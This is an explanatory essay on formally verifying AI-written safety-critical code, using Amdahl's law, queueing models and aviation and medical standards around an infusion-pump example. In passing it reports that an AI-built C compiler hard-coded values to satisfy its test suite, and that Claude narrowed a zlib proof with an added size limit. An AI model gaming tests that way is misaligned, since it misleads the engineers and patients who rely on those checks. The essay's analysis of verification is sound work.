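# Formal verification of AI-generated code, Amdahl's law, and why faster code writing may matter less than faster checking

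## The argument, and the terms it needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a precisely stated property under stated assumptions. The tools are decades old, but few companies have used them because the proofs required rare experts and years of work. AI systems now write proofs as well as code, so it matters where their speed helps most. One argument is that for safety-critical software, whose failure can cause death, injury or grave damage, as in aircraft, trains and medical devices, people spend most of their time checking code and little time writing it. An AI that writes code faster therefore saves less than one might expect, and an AI that made checking faster and stronger could save much more.

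AI already writes much of the code. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 estimated that AI agents wrote about 47% of their code without human involvement. Some AI companies report a much higher share. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Developers who work mainly in C and C++, the usual languages for the software inside devices, still write 38% of their code by hand, compared with 27% for developers as a whole.

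### One change to a medical pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. Suppose a hospital wants the pump to reject any rate above the hospital's limit for that drug, so that a nurse who means to enter 5 millilitres an hour of morphine can't enter 50 by mistake. The change might take only forty lines of code, but it still has to go through requirements, writing, review, testing, integration and approval.

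Engineers, nurses and safety staff first work out what the pump must do and write these requirements as numbered sentences, such as "The pump shall never deliver a drug faster than the stored limit for that drug." They also produce a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the new feature could hurt someone. For example, the hospital might never have entered a limit for this drug, or might have entered it in milligrams when the pump measures in millilitres. A doctor might also have good reason to exceed the limit in an emergency, but the pump will not allow it.

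Then someone writes the code, which produces a set of changed lines in the pump's source files. AI coding tools speed up this stage most directly.

In review, someone other than the author reads the changed lines, looks for mistakes and asks for corrections. Review produces comments, revised code and a record of who approved it.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Engineers would try a rate just under the limit, one at the limit, one just above it, and one for a drug with no stored limit. This produces a set of test cases, each tied to a requirement, along with the results and usually a measurement of which lines of code the tests ran. Fuzzing is testing with very many automatically generated inputs, such as millions of random key presses and damaged limit files, in the hope of causing a crash that nobody thought to look for.

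Integration joins the changed code to the rest of the pump's software, such as the alarms and the motor control, and runs all of it on real hardware. This can reveal faults that nobody could have seen in the forty lines alone. For example, if a nurse switches the drug while the pump is running, the motor might carry on for a few seconds under the old drug's limit. This stage produces a complete, release-ready version of the software and a report on how the device behaved.

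For approval, the manufacturer gathers the requirements, hazard analysis, review records and test results into a file meant to show that the changed pump is safe. A significant change may need clearance from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. For a smaller change, the manufacturer's own quality staff sign the file and keep it for inspectors. Either way, approval allows the manufacturer to ship the changed pump. If someone finds a fault late, the change goes back to an earlier stage and much of the checking starts over.

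Engineers use "verification" for all the work of finding out whether code does what it should, including review, testing, analysis and proof. Most of the items listed above for the pump are verification.

### Specifications, proofs and the program that checks them

A test tries one case at a time. A proof can deal with all of them at once, but only if somebody has first said exactly what is to be proved. That statement is the specification: the precise statement of what the program must do, against which one proves the program. The English requirement for the pump comes close, but it leaves things open. Does "deliver" include an extra dose that the nurse triggers by hand? Which limit holds at the moment when the drug changes? In the notation of logic the requirement might become:

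for every state *s* that the pump can reach: running(*s*) → rate(*s*) ≤ limit(drug(*s*))

The pump's specification is that whenever it is running, its rate is at or below the limit for the drug selected at that moment. Formal verification would mean proving that the actual code meets this specification, whatever keys the nurse presses and in whatever order. The proof might rest on assumptions, such as that the motor turns at the speed the software commands. It would not show that the code meets user intent, which is what the people who ordered or use the pump want from it, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

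People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The proof checker, also called the kernel, is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each finished proof. Lean is a big piece of software, but its creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in Lorica's October 2026 interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that someone relying on a result proved in Lean has to trust only the kernel. The editor support, the code generator and the other features play no part in accepting a proof. Users can also export a proof and run it through a different checker. De Moura said that two of these checkers have proofs of their own correctness.

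### Four premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument can be set out in full.

1. In safety-critical work, checking takes most of the time.
2. Faster code generation shortens only the writing.
3. Faster generation also adds code, and people have to check that code too.
4. AI can write proofs that a machine checks, so AI can speed up the checking as well.

*Conclusion:* in safety-critical software, formal verification could bring a larger gain than faster code writing.

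The gain here is the end-to-end speedup, which is the old total time divided by the new total time, measured from the first requirement to the approved release. If writing the pump's forty lines took a small part of the old total, even instant writing would save only that part, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

According to the premise about added code, making code easier to write worsens the problem by lengthening the queue at the next stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines each engineer merged into the company's codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, as Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in May 2026. If reviewers read no faster than before, they either fall behind or read less carefully.

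So far the argument is only a case against relying on faster writing. The premise about proofs makes it a case for formal verification, but only because a machine checks the proofs. AI can also review code and write tests, which may well save time, but someone then has to check whether the review was any good and whether the tests covered the cases that matter. With a machine-checked proof, nobody needs to trust the author, because the checker applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks.

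Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Slides from the Lean project, dated June 2026, quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

### Kleppmann's prediction

In *Prediction*, a December 2025 blog post, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Writing proofs had required PhD-level training and enormous labour. The team behind the seL4 operating-system kernel, for instance, spent 20 person-years on proofs for 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world knew how to do such work. For most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs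 that would remove them, so companies sensibly put up with the bugs. Kleppmann added that developers have even less reason to remove bugs because users bear much of the cost. Even makers of medical devices and aircraft seldom used formal methods.

Kleppmann argues that AI changes both sides of that calculation by making proofs easier to write and more necessary. Language models were already getting good at writing proof scripts. They still needed guidance from a human specialist at the time, but Kleppmann thought it was easy to imagine full automation within a few years. Proofs become more necessary because somebody must otherwise review all the code that AI produces. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. If a language model invents a false step in a proof, it does no harm, because the checker rejects the proof and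 the model has to try again. Programmers might eventually stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to writing the specification and checking that the proved properties were the ones people cared about. Writing a specification still takes expertise, but much less labour than writing a proof by hand. AI could help by translating between formal notation and ordinary language, though the translation might lose subtleties. Kleppmann's post supplies the premise about proofs and part of the premise about added code, but it does not cover how much of a project's time goes on checking.

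### De Moura's case

That arithmetic is more central to de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026). De Moura says that writing the code was never the slow part, and that projects have always spent longer on specifying, testing and verifying it. A good engineer usually has a clear idea of the intended product but can't afford to prove it correct. Certifying aerospace, automotive or medical devices takes years of effort, which de Moura thinks verified code generation could cut to weeks. For the small, fast routines that run machine learning on new hardware, months of testing might shrink to hours. These are projections, and de Moura is not a neutral party, as the creator of Lean and an executive at Amazon's cloud business. But they are the most ambitious version of the claim, in which verification speeds up development instead of slowing it down.

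De Moura is also more worried than Kleppmann about what happens in the meantime, because people stop reading code that is good enough most of the time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy admitted: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." (Diffs list the changed lines for a reviewer to check.) Even careful reading can miss serious bugs. Code review missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of people, for two years. Tests can also miss problems when an AI writes the code, because the AI can fit its code to the tests. De Moura points out that a 100,000-line C compiler, which Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for less than $20,000, contained fixed values to satisfy the test suite.

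De Moura therefore distinguishes between testing and proof. Testing, including fuzzing, takes little time or effort and finds surprising bugs, but it is hard to measure how much confidence it gives. A proof gives a guarantee about every input that its statement covers. De Moura wants the checker to be separate from the AI that wrote the code, and he sees a conflict of interest when one company supplies both.

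An experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, provides an example of such a guarantee. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any input smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompressing the result gives back exactly the original. Claude had added the size limit to get the proof through, not because compression required it, and de Moura expected such workarounds to disappear. By June the Lean slides included a version of the theorem without the fixed limit, in which the caller chooses the maximum size.

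De Moura admits that zlib is an easy case, since it does one thing at a time and has a clear published description. For programs without such a description, the essay suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification. The AI would then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer.

By the October interview, de Moura had found a further use for proofs. According to *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), AI agents later modified the Lean compression library repeatedly to make it faster, and the checker examined the proof after each change. A change that broke the guarantee could not be accepted until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, the modified library compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although other libraries were still faster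 and the Lean one used more memory. De Moura calls proofs guardrails because they let AI attempt optimizations that engineers would otherwise hesitate to make. If that holds more widely, stronger checking would also make writing code faster, because nobody would have to inspect each attempt in detail. Engineers would spend more of their time writing specifications and asking whether they capture what people want.

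Kleppmann's forecast has held up in one respect. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the researcher Alperen Keles (2026) wrote in November that after the past twelve months it was hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream. Keles is optimistic about the technique, but hearing that a system is "formally verified" does not make Keles confident that it is correct. People mean many different things by the phrase, and verified systems still have bugs.

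## Amdahl's law applied to a software project

Amdahl's law, which limits how much time faster code writing can save, began as an argument about hardware. By the mid-1960s, some designers believed that single computers had nearly reached their limits and wanted to connect many processors to share the work of one program. Gene Amdahl (1967), who designed computers at IBM, thought the results would disappoint them. About 40% of executed instructions were for "housekeeping", the work of managing data. These instructions seemed to have to run one after another, so extra processors would not help. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping, to about 20% of the original work, but probably couldn't cut it to a third. If the processors can't share a fifth of the work, the job still takes at least a fifth of its old time however many processors there are, so the machine is at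 most five times as fast. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

The 1967 paper contains no equations. Amdahl (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, recalled that he presented a formula in the accompanying talk as an upper limit for one kind of machine, and that he never called it a law. Willis Ware first called it that in a RAND report three years after the talk, according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015). Amdahl also recalled that nobody at the talk challenged the formula, though some listeners objected to the numbers because they thought more than half of a program could run in parallel. In software projects too, the formula is simple arithmetic, and people disagree about which numbers to put into it.

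### The formula

Let a whole job take 1 unit of time, and let p be the share of that time spent on the part that someone wants to speed up. The rest takes 1 − p. If the part becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s, so the whole job now takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s approaches zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function were infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times as fast.

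Nothing in the derivation is specific to computers. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a blog post by evnm, applies the law to a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying ready-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes, down from 60.

### A project of 100 days

In an invented project to add a large feature to the infusion pump, the team spends 20 days on requirements, 15 on writing the code, 50 on verification and 15 on integration and approval. Real projects divide their time in many ways, and the round numbers here are only for easy arithmetic.

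If AI makes writing the code ten times as fast, the writing takes 1.5 days, the other stages still take 85, and the project takes 86.5 days. If verification becomes ten times as fast instead, the project takes 55 days.

| What becomes faster | Requirements | Writing | Verification | Integration and approval | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 100 | 1.00 |
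| Writing, ten times | 20 | 1.5 | 50 | 15 | 86.5 | 1.16 |
| Verification, ten times | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 55 | 1.82 |
| Both, ten times | 20 | 1.5 | 5 | 15 | 41.5 | 2.41 |
| Both, with no time left in either | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 35 | 2.86 |

An AI that writes code a hundred times as fast would save only 1.35 days more than one that writes it ten times as fast. Even instant writing would make the whole project only 1.18 times as fast. Making verification 1.43 times as fast would cut it from 50 days to 35, which saves the same 15 days as instant writing. This result depends on how the project's time is divided. If writing took 50 days and verification 15, the comparison would be reversed.

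Each improvement also produces a larger relative speedup once the other has been made. Tenfold faster writing saves 13.5 days whether or not verification has improved, but saving 13.5 days out of 100 is a speedup of 1.16, while saving 13.5 days out of 55 is a speedup of 1.33. A company that had sped up its verification would therefore have more reason to want fast code generation. After both improvements, requirements, integration and approval take 35 of the remaining 41.5 days, so better tools for writing and checking could save at most another 6.5 days.

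### When verification grows with the code

The table assumes that AI writes as much code as people would, and that this code takes as much checking. But the first section's premise is that AI leads to more code, so the formula needs a term for the added code.

It helps to write Amdahl's law for any number of stages. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, treats it as a harmonic mean, in which one adds up each stage's share of the old time divided by its speedup and then takes the reciprocal. To allow for growth, multiply each share by the growth in that stage's load:

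S = 1 / (f₁g₁/s₁ + f₂g₂/s₂ + …)

Here f is a stage's share of the original total time, g is its new amount of work divided by the old amount, and s is the new speed of that work divided by the old speed. If g is 1 for every stage, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

With writing ten times as fast, all the stages except verification take 20 + 1.5 + 15 = 36.5 days. If verification then grew from 50 days to 63.5, a 27% rise, the project would take 100 days again, and the whole gain from faster writing would be lost. If writing took no time, a 30% rise in verification would cancel the gain.

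A feature could need more checking because the AI writes more code for it than a person would. Reviewers might also read the code more slowly because nobody on the team remembers why it works the way it does, or the code might contain more mistakes, so that the team has to repeat its tests. Suppose the AI writes twice as much code for the pump's feature and verification takes twice as long. Writing takes 3 days, verification takes 100, and the whole project takes 138, compared with 100 without AI. Verification would have to become 1.6 times as fast just to bring the project back to 100 days. If it became ten times as fast, the project would take 48 days, even with twice as much code.

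Two 2026 papers bear on whether g is likely to double, but neither measures it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) cites a large company where output doubled under a productivity mandate and the reviewers' load doubled with it. This supports the idea that checking grows in proportion to code, but it doesn't establish that each feature took more work to check. If the company produced twice as many useful features, the load per feature stayed the same and g is still 1, but if it produced the same features with twice the code, g is 2. Counting lines or merged changes doesn't distinguish between these cases. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manual review takes three to four times as long as the AI takes to generate the code. This compares two stages after the arrival of AI, so it doesn't measure g, but it suggests that little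 time is left to save in writing code.

### Stages that overlap

Amdahl's law also assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. But testers might spend some of the 50 days of verification preparing test cases from the requirements while programmers write the code. If they spend 15 days on this alongside the 15 days of writing, the project takes 85 days. Writing the code faster then saves no time, because the testers still need their 15 days. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar overlap in chip design between the time engineers need to construct a design, to build the case for accepting it, and to manufacture or observe the physical device. If the first period is shortened, the others may still limit the schedule.

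Writing code faster can also shorten other stages, which the formula doesn't account for. If an AI can build a working version of the pump's new screen in an afternoon, nurses can try it before the engineers settle the requirements. They might notice that the pump rejects a dose they need in an emergency, a problem that would otherwise have come up during integration and made the team start over. The formula could include this effect as a g below 1 for requirements or verification, but someone would have to measure it first.

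### Many changes at once

The 100 days are how long one project takes from beginning to end. A company usually has many changes under way, and its programmers can write the next one while reviewers check the last. Its throughput, the number of changes it completes in a day, therefore matters too, and the slowest stage limits it. Suppose the programmers can write 8 changes a day, the reviewers can check 10 and the integration team can handle 12. The company completes 8 a day. If AI lets the programmers write 80, the company completes at most 10, because the reviewers can't go any faster. Writing code ten times faster raises throughput by at most 25%. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes much the same effect at a large organisation.

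Changes have to wait long before the reviewers reach their limit. The simplest model of this is a queue in which a single reviewer or team handles changes one at a time, and the gaps between arrivals and the review times both vary randomly, following exponential distributions. If an average of *a* changes arrive per day and the reviewers can handle an average of *m*, a change spends an average of 1/(*m* − *a*) days in review, including the wait, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives. This holds only while *a* is smaller than *m*.

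If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, each change takes half a day on average to get through review. That average rises to one day at 9 arrivals, two days at 9.5, and ten days at 9.9. The review itself takes a tenth of a day in every case, and the rest is waiting. The waits are long because changes arrive irregularly. On a quiet morning the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save that spare time for a busy afternoon. By Little's law, the average number of changes in review is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in review, so it rises from 4 to 19 as arrivals go from 8 a day to 9.5. If more than 10 arrive per day, the backlog keeps growing.

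This makes faster checking worth more than Amdahl's law suggests, at least for busy reviewers. If 9.5 changes arrive a day, a 10% increase in the reviewers' capacity, from 10 changes a day to 11, cuts the mean time in review from two days to two-thirds of a day. If only 5 arrive a day, the same increase saves well under an hour per change.

### What overloaded reviewers do

Real review times vary more than the simple queue model assumes, partly because some missed errors need repair later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews drafts from an AI and later has to repair any errors it missed. In the paper's example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, most tasks take only half an hour of review, but 15% return later for a repair that takes more than two hours on average. The AI reduces the mean time per task to 0.85 hours,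 but the occasional long repair delays every task queued behind it.

If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait before work starts of 0.55 hours for manual work and 0.71 hours with AI. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team is using more than about three-quarters of its capacity. The longer wait does little harm in this example, because both methods take about 1.55 hours once the time spent on the task itself is included. The example is more useful as a warning against judging a tool by the average time per task.

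Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how carefully an overloaded team would check. An hour spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers who weigh that delay against the harm from a missed error will let more drafts through unread as the queue grows. In one of their calculations, as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the estimated chance of error below which reviewers skip a draft rises from 11% to 33%. This threshold is lower when a missed error would do more harm, so a pump manufacturer would probably skip far fewer drafts than a photo app company. But if the manufacturer insists on fully reviewing every change, its queue will be longer.

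*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes taking people out of the review queue. It argues that human review can't keep pace with AI and becomes a formality under pressure, and that coding agents can achieve every goal of review faster and for less money. This would certainly raise m, but it's less clear that the reviews would be good enough for a pump. Wang points out that several AI agents may share training data, assumptions or a mistaken specification, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. A proof checker avoids part of this problem, but it can't correct a mistaken specification.

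### Gustafson's objection

People often use extra speed to do more work, not to finish the same work sooner. Gustafson (1988) raised this objection to Amdahl's argument in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, citing experiments with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The team ran three physics programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial, meaning the processors couldn't share it. Amdahl's formula would limit such programs to speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

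They did it by making the problem bigger along with the machine. With more processors, a physicist can use a finer grid or simulate more steps in the same running time. Let N be the number of processors and q the share of the running time that the parallel machine spends on serial work. A single processor would have to do all the parallel work itself, so it would take q + (1 − q)N times as long. Gustafson called this ratio the scaled speedup. For a fixed q, it grows linearly with N and has no upper limit.

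For the 100-day project, the objection would be that the team still spends 15 days writing but produces ten times as much code with AI. The work it completes in 100 days would once have taken 85 + 150 = 235 days, so the speedup would be 2.35, not 1.16.

But Gustafson's formula keeps the serial part constant. That was reasonable at Sandia, where the serial part consisted of things like loading the program, which takes about as long for a fine grid as for a coarse one. By contrast, if the team writes ten times as much code, it has ten times as much to verify, which would take 500 days at the old speed.

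One can redo the calculation with verification growing in proportion to the code. Assuming, generously, that requirements, integration and approval still take 35 days however much the team writes, 65 days remain for writing and verification. If writing is ten times as fast, the original amount of code takes 1.5 + 50 = 51.5 days to write and check, so the team can produce 1.26 times as much code as before. If only verification is ten times as fast, the team can produce 3.25 times as much. If both are, the original amount takes 6.5 days, and the team can produce ten times as much. Gustafson's optimism is therefore mostly unjustified unless checking speeds up along with writing.

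Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws don't contradict each other. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) shows that Gustafson's formula turns into Amdahl's when the shares of time are recalculated for the larger job. In the 235-day version of the project, writing would have taken 150 days, or 64% of the time, and verification only 21%. Anyone who uses Gustafson's formula here is assuming that writing code takes up most of the project, which is unlikely for a medical device.

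### The Novelty Bottleneck

Checking isn't the only human work that may grow with the size of a program. People also have to decide what they want and tell the AI. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, built a model of this in March 2026. A task consists of E small decisions, such as what the pump should do if a nurse enters a dose with no decimal point. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of the decisions are novel, which means that the AI can't predict what the person wants and somebody has to specify it. People also spend time verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces for the AI. The total human effort is

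H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verification, correction and breaking up the task. If these costs and ν are constant, twice the task takes twice the human effort. A better AI makes the number in the brackets smaller, but effort still grows in proportion to E. Liang compares ν to the serial share in Amdahl's law, since adding more AI agents doesn't reduce it.

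Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found that human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size. This result follows from the simulation's design, which assigns a fixed average effort to each decision, and Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is an assumption. With 30% of decisions novel, a weaker AI left people with 0.84 units of effort per decision, while a stronger one that corrected most of its own mistakes left them with 0.36. Specifying the novel decisions took 0.30 units in both cases, which was about a third of the human effort with the weaker AI and more than four-fifths with the stronger one.

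For teams, Liang adds the work of coordinating people and fitting their output together, which increases as the AI gets faster. When the AI cuts the work per decision tenfold, the best team size for a task of 5,000 decisions falls from 100 people to 18, but the task still takes 55% as long as before. Liang chose the figures for the added work as illustrations, so the percentages mean little, but faster generation again creates more work at a later stage.

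The model may be wrong to treat decisions as roughly independent, with each one needing its own instruction. The pump's rule that the rate must never exceed the limit settles what the code must do wherever the rate can change, and it doesn't get longer if the programmers add twenty more such places. Liang accepts that a general instruction can settle many smaller decisions, but thinks specification would still grow nearly in proportion to the task. Liang's argument for this is brief, and it seems more plausible for a full description of what the pump does than for a few safety rules.

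The model also assumes that the AI doesn't learn during a task. If it could work out a hospital's preferences from the first few answers, later decisions would need less and less explanation, and human effort could grow much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to be wrong. But people often don't know what they want until they see a first version, which would add to the human effort. The field studies that Liang cites don't show whether the model is right, because most of them compare work with AI to work without it. A test of the model would have to give the same AI larger and larger tasks and measure how human effort grew.

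For formal verification, the most important assumption is that people have to inspect the output. Liang says machine-checked proofs could break this assumption, because the human effort needed for verification might then not grow with the program's length. People would still have to specify the novel decisions, since checking an answer doesn't establish which answer they wanted. With the stronger AI in Liang's simulation, eliminating the effort of verification would lower human effort only from 0.36 units per decision to 0.34. But Liang had set the effort of verification at 0.02 units, a fiftieth of the effort of specifying a novel decision, whereas in the 100-day project verification takes two and a half times as long as requirements.

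## Where the effort goes in safety-critical software

In the invented 100-day project, verification takes half the time. Companies that make aircraft, trains and medical devices may spend a larger share on it, because they have to convince a regulator that their software is safe. Aviation engineers have written extensively about what evidence this requires and what it costs.

### What the aviation standard requires

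Software for commercial aircraft has to satisfy the standard DO-178C, published in late 2011 as the successor to DO-178B (1992). The standard lists objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements, but doesn't prescribe how to develop the software. The developer has to produce evidence for each objective that applies.

DO-178C sets more objectives for more dangerous software. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes levels from A, for software whose failure could kill many people and destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Verification accounts for more of the objectives than any other kind of work, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The developer must meet some objectives "with independence", which means the people who check an item can't be the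 people who developed it.

The developer also has to trace every requirement through to the finished program. Engineers start with high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do. They use these to write low-level requirements, which describe what each small piece of code must do, and then write the code. They must link each high-level requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. If a programmer or an AI adds an extra feature, someone must either write a requirement for it or remove it.

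*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how Airbus traditionally checked its safety-critical software. Engineers reviewed each requirement, design and piece of code against what it was derived from, then reviewed it again for accuracy, consistency and fit with the hardware. Testers ran every function on the type of computer used in the aircraft. They worked out the test inputs and expected results by hand from the written requirement, and colleagues then reviewed the tests. A function of a few dozen lines could therefore need a written requirement, a set of tests and several separate reviews, all of which would still be needed if an AI wrote the function in a second.

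### Four tests for one decision

Testers also need a way to judge when they have tested enough. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that nobody has found an objective measure of software quality. The industry therefore relies partly on structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage requires every yes-or-no decision in the program to come out both ways. Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, in which the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

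Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after landing to press the wheels onto the runway. In a simplified version of the rule, they rise if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the landing gear carries the aircraft's weight (B) or the wheels are spinning fast (C). In code, the decision is A and (B or C).

| Test | Armed (A) | Weight on wheels (B) | Wheels spinning (C) | Spoilers rise |
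|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so arming the spoilers affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the weight, and tests 3 and 4 for the wheels. These four tests achieve MC/DC, although the three conditions have eight combinations. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For twenty conditions, the minimum is 21 tests, compared with more than a million.

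If the programmer forgot about the wheels and wrote "A and B", tests 1 and 2 would achieve decision coverage and both would pass, but test 4 would reveal the mistake. If the programmer instead wrote "exclusive or" in place of "or", the spoilers would rise only if exactly one of B and C was true. All four tests would pass, with full MC/DC, but the spoilers would stay down whenever the gear carried the weight and the wheels were spinning, as in every normal landing. A real team would surely test a normal landing, but in a decision with twenty conditions, the faulty combination might be one that nobody thought of.

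Even this limited assurance is unpopular. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports that many developers in a survey of the aviation software industry said MC/DC was difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive.

Rail and medical standards also require more checking for more dangerous software. The European rail standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, listed recommended techniques for each safety integrity level, up to SIL 4. It "highly recommended" formal methods at the top two levels, giving rail engineers an official reason to use proofs before aviation engineers had one. For medical devices, IEC 62304 has three classes, from A, where a failure can't injure anyone, to C, where it could cause death or serious injury. The infusion pump would probably be in class C, so the manufacturer would have to document a detailed design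 and verify each unit of software. IEC 62304 doesn't require a particular coverage measure such as MC/DC, which leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement.

### What share of the effort is verification?

Few figures have been published, and most come without a stated method. The best-known split is a rule of thumb from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which gives a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to early testing and a quarter to testing the whole system. Brooks based it on his experience managing the development of a large operating system at IBM, not on a survey. The rule is half a century old and was not specific to safety-critical software.

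Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, write that verifying avionics software can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of its development. They cite a NASA call for research proposals, not a study. Even if the figure is right, it is a maximum and not an average.

Brahmi and colleagues put verification at more than half the cost of avionics software in general, and at about 70% and rising at Airbus. Airbus should know what it spends, but the paper doesn't explain what the company counted as verification or which projects the figure covers. Brahmi and colleagues were also presenting new tools for reducing that cost, so they had some reason to stress it. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, an earlier Airbus paper by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues (2009), calls verification the heaviest task in development but gives no percentage.

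People in the industry also often repeat a percentage for what certification adds to a project. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* puts it at 25% to 40%, compared with projects that don't have to comply. This range has no traceable study behind it, and a similar one was already circulating for DO-178B. The IBM figure also doesn't show how the total divides between writing and checking.

The table puts three of these shares into Amdahl's formula. If a project spends seven times as much on verification as on everything else, verification takes seven-eighths (87.5%) of the total.

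| Origin of the share | Verification | Speedup if everything else took no effort | Speedup if verification were ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's rule of thumb | 50% | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Airbus's in-house figure | 70% | 1.43 | 2.70 |
| The "seven times" maximum | 87.5% | 1.14 | 4.71 |

The Airbus figure is probably the best of the three, because it at least comes from a company describing its own projects. By that figure, an AI that did all the requirements, design, coding and integration instantly would make the project only 1.43 times as fast. Making verification 1.75 times as fast would save just as much time. None of the avionics figures separates coding from the other work, but coding must take less than the remaining 30%, so instant coding alone would gain less. If coding took one sixth of the time, as Brooks estimated, doing it instantly would make the project 1.2 times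 as fast.

For the two avionics figures, however, these speedups are savings in money or effort, not necessarily in calendar time. A company could spend 70% of its budget on verification but much less than 70% of its schedule if many testers worked in parallel or started before the code was finished. The end-to-end speedup depends on the schedule, which the Airbus figure doesn't measure.

Checking plausibly takes most of the time in avionics, where the available figures all put verification above half of the cost, although the 70% figure is only approximate. For medical devices, the argument depends on the similarity between their standards and those for avionics.

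### Which checks can a proof replace?

A proof saves no effort if the developer still has to do all the old checks. If the team in the 100-day project spent 5 days on proofs and then did its usual 50 days of verification, the project would take 105 days, though the software might be safer.

For a long time, aviation companies that wanted to replace tests with formal methods had to negotiate this with the authorities, because DO-178B treated formal methods as a possible addition to testing. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, which allows proofs to replace some tests. DO-333 covers several formal methods, including theorem proving and automatic analysis of a program's possible values.

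MC/DC doesn't apply to proofs, because they have no test cases whose coverage one could measure. According to Moy and Ledinot, DO-333 instead requires the developer to show that every requirement has a proof and to justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values that a sensor can produce. The requirements must also be complete, in the limited sense that they specify an output for every possible input. Spoiler requirements that covered only the case where the pilot had armed the spoilers would fail this check.

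The developer must then show that each output depends only on the inputs it should, for example, that the cabin temperature can't affect the spoilers. People must also look for code that matches no requirement. DO-333 doesn't allow a formal tool to do this job, because any practical tool would miss some cases. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't solve the more general problem of finding every missing requirement.

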